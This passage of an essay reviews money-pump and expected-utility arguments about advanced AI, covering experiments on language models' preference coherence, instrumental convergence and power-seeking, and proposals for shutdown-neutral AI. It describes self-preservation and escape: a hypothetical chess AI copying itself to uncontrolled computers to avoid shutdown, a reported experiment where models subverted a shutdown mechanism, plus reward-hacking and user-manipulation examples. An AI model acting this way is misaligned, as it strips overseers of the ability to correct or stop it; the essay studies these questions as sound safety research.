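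On science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, the score rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers helped, because the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of answers.

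This is only indirect evidence about exploitation, because a model could have the same goal throughout and still make scattered mistakes in pursuing it. But it counts against the assumption that a more capable system must act more like a maximiser on every task, and long, hard tasks are where people would most want to predict what an advanced AI will do.

Forecasts give a more direct measure of losses. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would lie in various ranges. In one case the answers were 40% for a fall of up to one standard deviation, 38.33% for a rise of up to one, and 81.67% for either. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. Someone who bought bets paying $1 on each of the first two and sold a bet paying $1 on the third, at those prices, would make 3.34 cents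 whatever happened.

Across models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked. Models with more accurate forecasts also tended to have more coherent ones, with a rank correlation of 0.91, which fits Bales's weaker claim quite well. However, the most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, even though the 15 models included far newer ones such as Claude Fable 5, so being better at most things evidently doesn't guarantee being more coherent. The bets were hypothetical, and they tested the models' probabilities, not their preferences.

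### Goldstein's argument from next-word prediction

So far the question has been whether models happen to be coherent. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the way they work prevents it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then either outputs the likeliest or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose its probabilities over three actions reflect these rankings:

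- A, B, C: 0.4
- B, C, A: 0.2
- C, A, B: 0.2
- C, B, A: 0.2

When the model is asked to choose between A and B, answer A has probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. B has probability 0.6 against C, and C has probability 0.6 against A. A model that outputs the most likely answer therefore has circular preferences and will pay a small price for each swap. This is the same as the directors' majority vote, with probabilities in place of directors. Drawing answers at random is worse, because any two different rankings are then enough to produce a cycle.

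The argument assumes that the model's answers to differently worded questions all reflect the same underlying rankings, and that the model is uncertain enough about them. If one ranking had a probability above 0.5, a model that always gave the most likely answer would follow that ranking every time and never cycle. Goldstein expects the uncertainty to last, because a model trained to predict varied human text does best by spreading its probabilities.

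Goldstein's argument would be more persuasive if models were trained only to predict. Developers also train them to give answers that people prefer, which could concentrate the probability on one answer, but Goldstein sets this training aside as irrelevant. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same forecast in all five repeats for 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, so its probabilities were evidently not very spread out. The low rate of cycles in Mazeika's largest models also suggests this kind of concentration. Goldstein has described one way a language model could become exploitable, but "never" is too strong.

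He also limits the argument to cases where each question comes in a separate session. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing, so it can make the next answer fit them. Similarly, when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock to GPT-OSS-120B in one query, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. This matters for Goldstein's suggestion that humans could use money pumps to take resources away from a rogue AI, because they might have to keep restarting the conversation.

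### A series of trades

Most of these experiments present one pair of options at a time, whereas a money pump is a series of trades. An agent in a series can remember what it gave up and consider what is coming, so it might give circular answers to separate questions and still refuse to pay for something it has just traded away. Gustafsson has pumps that work on agents with foresight, but whether a particular model would fall for them depends on how it behaves over the whole series. Forced choices between two options also can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, and the dispute over completeness is about such gaps. Finally, a model's stated preferences may not match what it will work to get.

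Conversely, a model can give transitive answers and still be open to manipulation. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. Their choices were almost perfectly transitive. But how much a model valued an option could change with its place in the list or with the addition of a clearly inferior third option. An exploiter who controlled the presentation might get a model to sell an option under one arrangement and buy it back under another. These effects changed choices only when the model was nearly indifferent, so the exploiter would probably gain little from each trade.

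*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives a limit on such losses for a related case, in which a system's current valuations differ from those it expects to have after learning more. If D is the distance between the two sets of predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, a series of contracts that each look fair can take at most D/(1 + D) of the system's starting wealth. This limit is a fifth when D = 0.25, and never more than half. The calculation shows how much an exploiter could take, but not what a model would do if offered the contracts.

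The closest thing to a direct test is a 2025 paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper. Andrews reports that they constructed Dutch books and money pumps against language models, but he doesn't make clear whether the models accepted the trades one after another or the researchers calculated the losses from separate answers. In a clear test, researchers would give a model something to lose, offer it the trades in turn and check what it held at the end. They would need to do this both in one continuous conversation and with a fresh session for every offer, because Goldstein's argument implies that a money pump should work only in the second case.

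## What a utility function predicts, and the case that AI would seek power

According to the informativeness premise, if an advanced AI avoided every money pump and acted as if maximising expected utility, knowing this would help people predict its actions. Bales calls the premise "false in the most extreme way possible", because every behaviour maximises some utility function.

### Dated fruit and twitching robots

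A utility function can represent the trader who paid to go from apple to banana to carrot and back to apple, whose preferences seemed incoherent, if outcomes include the time at which the trader has each fruit. The trader may want a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. Suppose that having the right fruit at each time is worth 2 units, having any other fruit is worth 1, and each trade costs a penny, which is worth 0.1. Making all three trades then yields 2 + 2 + 2 − 0.3 = 5.7, while keeping the apple throughout yields 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. On this description, the trader maximises utility by paying three pence for variety.

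A similar trick works for any agent. If we assign positive utility to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else, it maximises expected utility by construction. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this point in the AI debate in a 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, using the example of a robot that only twitches. In Grace's (2021) restatement, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the robot's utility function gives 1 if it makes exactly the twitch it does make, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise.

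A function like this predicts nothing, since an observer has to know every twitch before writing it down. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* replies that although everything maximises some utility function, a system's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is using the model, if it is a good idea to model the system as a maximiser. That is plausible, but the money pump arguments don't show that modelling a system this way will be a good idea.

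Gustafsson blocks the appeal to dates by adding a rule that outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. If there is no reason to value a banana at time 1 differently from the same banana at time 2, the two count as the same outcome and the trader's preferences form a cycle again. But the rule is less useful for predicting what an AI will do, because training might give it a preference that nobody could have a good reason for.

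Another reply assumes that the trader wants money for what it can buy and doesn't care in which order the fruit arrives. Paying three pence to get back the original apple is then a waste, and coherence rules it out. Yudkowsky's example of Alice, who traded away three apples for nothing, makes a similar assumption, because it treats apples and oranges as resources she wants more of. Real agents nearly always need something scarce, so the assumption is often easy to make.

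This reply is correct but incomplete, and it suggests that Bales's objection affects more than the informativeness premise. If we can always justify a trade by counting the same fruit at different times as different outcomes, the fruit trader never suffered a loss and nobody can be money-pumped. Anyone who accepts the money-pump arguments has already assumed that an apple is as good at one time as at another and that pennies matter. Given those assumptions, the claim that an AI maximises expected utility is informative, because the utilities must be assigned to fruit and money. But these assumptions are about what the AI wants, and they don't follow from the four axioms.

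### Limits on utilities and probabilities

Bales's remedy is to limit the utility functions used to model an AI, provided that the limits plausibly describe real systems. If advanced AI develops recognisably from current techniques, research on those techniques could supply the limits. Alternatively, there may be general reasons to expect fairly simple utility functions. Perhaps they take less computation, or successful agents tend to favour simplicity. A function that specifies a twitch for every possible history of the world would then be very unlikely.

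Predicting what an AI will do also requires limits on the probabilities it might assign. Suppose an AI wants only money and turns down a bet that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. It is still maximising expected utility if it thinks the probability of heads is below 2/7. Bales suggests assuming that an AI's probabilities will roughly follow the evidence, which would rule out this explanation when the coin looks fair.

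The EU argument was attractive because it seemed to allow predictions from very little information. But with the limits added, a forecaster needs substantive knowledge of an AI's goals before the theory predicts anything, and Bales thinks such knowledge is hard to get for systems that don't exist yet.

### Preferences offered as rewards

Researchers can test part of the remedy on language models. If a utility function fitted to a model's choices describes the model's goals, it should also predict what the model does in other settings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

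They fitted the utilities in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues. Each model chose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving the lives of people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and enacting various policies. The fitted utilities had a mean accuracy of 94.4% in predicting choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting, and the worst of the 28 fits had an accuracy of 88.9%.

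The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of language models compared the entries without seeing the promises.

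Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Even a promise to save 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. The models had room to improve. When the prompt urged them to do well, their entries won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations.

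When the prompt promised that winning would fund something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for which the prompt named no outcome. This makes it hard to explain the main result by saying that the models ignored or disbelieved all the promises.

The study doesn't prove that the models aren't maximisers, because Bales's argument implies that some utility function fits both their choices and their essays. But that function isn't the one the researchers fitted to the choices, or at least the fitted function leaves out whatever determines how well a model writes. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models, and writing quality is a narrow kind of behaviour. Even so, a utility function can predict one kind of choice very accurately and help little in predicting what a model will work for.

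### From chess games to power

The informativeness premise matters most for arguments about risk, where people want to know whether an AI would try to gain power. Bales sketches how a limited utility function might let us predict this. In his example, an AI gains one unit of utility for each chess game it wins. It doesn't matter where or when the games take place, and more wins always add utility.

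Suppose the AI wins 1,000 games a day and its owners plan to switch it off in ten days. If it cooperates, its expected utility is 10,000 units. It could instead try to copy itself to computers that the owners don't control, with a 10% chance of running for ten years and a 90% chance that they notice and switch it off at once. The attempt has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1,000 × 3,650 = 365,000 units, so a maximiser makes it. If the AI instead gained one unit for winning today's game and nothing for anything else, running for ten years would not add to its utility.

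The general argument goes like this:

1. Advanced AI will have goals and pursue them competently.
2. Some of these goals will cover long periods and large areas, and will be hard to satisfy.
3. Resources and survival are useful for a wide variety of such goals. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed.
4. So some advanced AI systems will seek power, and they may get it.
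5. If their goals conflict with human interests, the result could be catastrophic.

The EU argument could support only the claim that AI will have goals, and it isn't sufficient even for that. The twitching robot is a maximiser and has no use for power. An AI also doesn't have to be a maximiser to be dangerous. A system with circular preferences about fruit might still want to win chess games, realise that it can't win any once its owners switch it off, and try to stop them.

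Maximising matters more for the size of the gambles an AI would take. The chess AI accepts a 90% chance of immediate shutdown because its utility rises in proportion to the number of wins and it weights each outcome by its probability. A system that had the same goal but was more cautious about risk might cooperate with its owners.

Current models give some evidence that resistance to shutdown doesn't depend on satisfying the axioms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which a model had several tasks to complete and learned that starting the next one would lead to its shutdown. Models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Nobody has shown that these models are expected utility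 maximisers, and the experiments on language models' preferences suggest that they are not.

### Where the goals would come from

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the case for catastrophic risk and treat coherence arguments as only one reason to expect AI to have goals. The other reason, from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is that goals are useful. A system that keeps aiming at a result is well placed to carry out complex tasks in the real world, so developers may build such systems deliberately, or training may produce them without anyone intending it. This argument doesn't rely on money pumps, and neither does the opposing view of the researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that advanced AI without goals is both possible and desirable.

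Training can also produce the wrong goal. In one of their examples, developers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. In another, a system learned to collect shields as protection from monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Bales and colleagues conclude that arguments about power would improve with more attention to the goals that AI systems are likely to develop. Bales makes the same point about utility functions. He refers readers to *Deceit and Power*, a chapter he wrote with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, for the step from wide-ranging goals to seeking resources and survival.

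Coherence might still help predict behaviour. Grace accepts that a maximiser could behave in any way, but argues that this leaves open which behaviour is likely. Her example is an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original deal. An outsider could invent a utility function that favours this sequence. But if the assistant's only aims are a good membership and more money for its user, its preferences conflict, and it or its makers have a reason to change them.

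Grace expects such changes to make a system more effective at what it roughly wanted before. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting to ride a dolphin, or to carry out one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. Because it wastes less, it pursues its goals more forcefully.

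This is a good answer to anyone who infers from Shah's point that coherence has no effect on behaviour. But it applies only to systems that already have something like preferences, so it explains how goals might become more coherent but not where they come from. Grace also admits that nobody knows how strong the effect is, and notes that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. Zhou and Ackerman's result raises another doubt, because the preferences a model expresses in forced choices may not drive the rest of its behaviour.

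### How far power predicts behaviour

Even if an AI has goals, most goals might not lead it to seek power. Tarsney (2025) addresses this question with proofs in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He assumes that the AI maximises expected utility, although he doubts the money-pump argument for this. His results therefore don't need the EU argument to succeed, but they apply only to systems that at least approximately maximise expected utility. He also attaches utility only to final outcomes, which excludes the twitching robot.

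Tarsney defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. He then imagines an agent with random goals, generated by a process that treats all outcomes alike and could produce any utility function except one that is indifferent to everything. If one position offers every option that another offers and some extra ones, such an agent is more likely to choose the position with more options. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the larger, because it includes a version of the agent's best option from the smaller range with a slightly higher chance of an outcome the agent likes better.

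This gives some support to the idea that AI would try to survive. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, but it also has other options.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle all of them. His proof uses an example, shown here with ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest.

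| Agent's goal | Expected utility if it eliminates an outcome | Expected utility if it promotes an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome (utility 0, all others 1) | 1 | 11/12 |
| Achieve one good outcome (utility 1, all others 0) | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent wants power to prevent the worst outcomes if it is easy to please, and to bring about the best ones if it is hard to please. We need to know which kind of agent it is to predict what it will choose.

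The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would have reason to seek it, unless they already had good prospects or the attempt required large sacrifices. Tarsney's results are therefore most predictive if some AI has a good chance of dominating everyone else, and much less so if AI systems have many rivals, because seeking power is then risky and means giving up other things. Tarsney uses random goals to represent ignorance about an AI's goals, and doesn't claim that training will produce goals at random.

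### Dropping the axioms on purpose

If AI doesn't have to be a maximiser, developers may be able to make it safer by building a different kind of system. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite Bales in arguing that expected utility theory is a weak tool for analysing AI and that developers don't need to design AI to fit it. They suggest predicting AI behaviour from how developers train it, from what succeeds in economic or evolutionary competition, or from what a system with limited computing power can work out. For instance, economic incentives might favour AI services with narrow tasks over agents with broad goals.

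Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose designing AI that behaves like a tool, pursuing a goal within one task without caring which task it gets. Giving an assistant a different reward for each task doesn't achieve this. If it gets 10 units for answering an easy question and 2 for a hard one, and tries to maximise the total, it has a reason to manipulate its user into asking easy questions. They would instead give it preferences between ways of handling the same series of tasks, with preferential gaps between different series.

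This idea generalises Thornley's proposal for AI that doesn't resist shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues summarise the theorems behind that proposal. An AI that prefers its shutdown button to remain unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed. An AI discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Thornley suggests having the AI rank outcomes in which shutdown happens at the same time, but not rank outcomes in which it happens at different times against each other.

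A chess AI built in this way might prefer 11 wins to 10 before a shutdown on Tuesday, but have no preference between 10 wins before a shutdown on Tuesday and 40 before a shutdown on Friday, even if the 40 became 41. It couldn't simply be indifferent between the two, because one extra win would then make it prefer Friday. Petersen's theorems give some reason to think that an AI could keep such gaps in its preferences without falling for money pumps. But a gap only removes the AI's reason to resist shutdown, and its preferences would still permit it to resist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede that nobody yet knows how to engineer these preferences at scale.

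Benavoli and colleagues would also drop continuity, because they want obedience to a shutdown instruction to take absolute priority over the AI's other tasks, so that no task can outweigh it. If disobedience instead carried a penalty of 1,000 units, a task worth 1,001 would outweigh it. But an AI with this absolute priority would be quasi-exploitable, giving up any amount of useful work to remove the slightest risk of disobeying.

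These proposals give up completeness and continuity, the two axioms that money-pump arguments support least. The failure of the exploitability premise is therefore good news for designers, because competition may put little pressure on an AI to abandon the preferences that make it safe.

### Several models at once

Bales would use expected utility theory alongside looser ideas of goal-directedness, because he thinks no single model of AI is likely to be the right one. Game theory could model how AI systems interact with humans, institutions and each other, and predictive processing, a theory of the mind from cognitive science, might also apply to AI. He sees some merit in the argument for dropping expected utility theory altogether, which is that a forecaster needs to know an AI's goals anyway, so perhaps the goals are what matter and the exact mathematics adds little. But he thinks this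 argument sets up a false choice, since forecasters can use several models together.

Bales expects even a combination of models to be limited, and describes such models as "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty". They can also disagree. Expected utility theory predicts that the chess AI will gamble on escaping, while a looser model, which treats the AI as wanting to win games but avoiding large risks, predicts that it will cooperate. Bales gives no rule for choosing between them, and the choice would have to rest on evidence about how that system handles risk.
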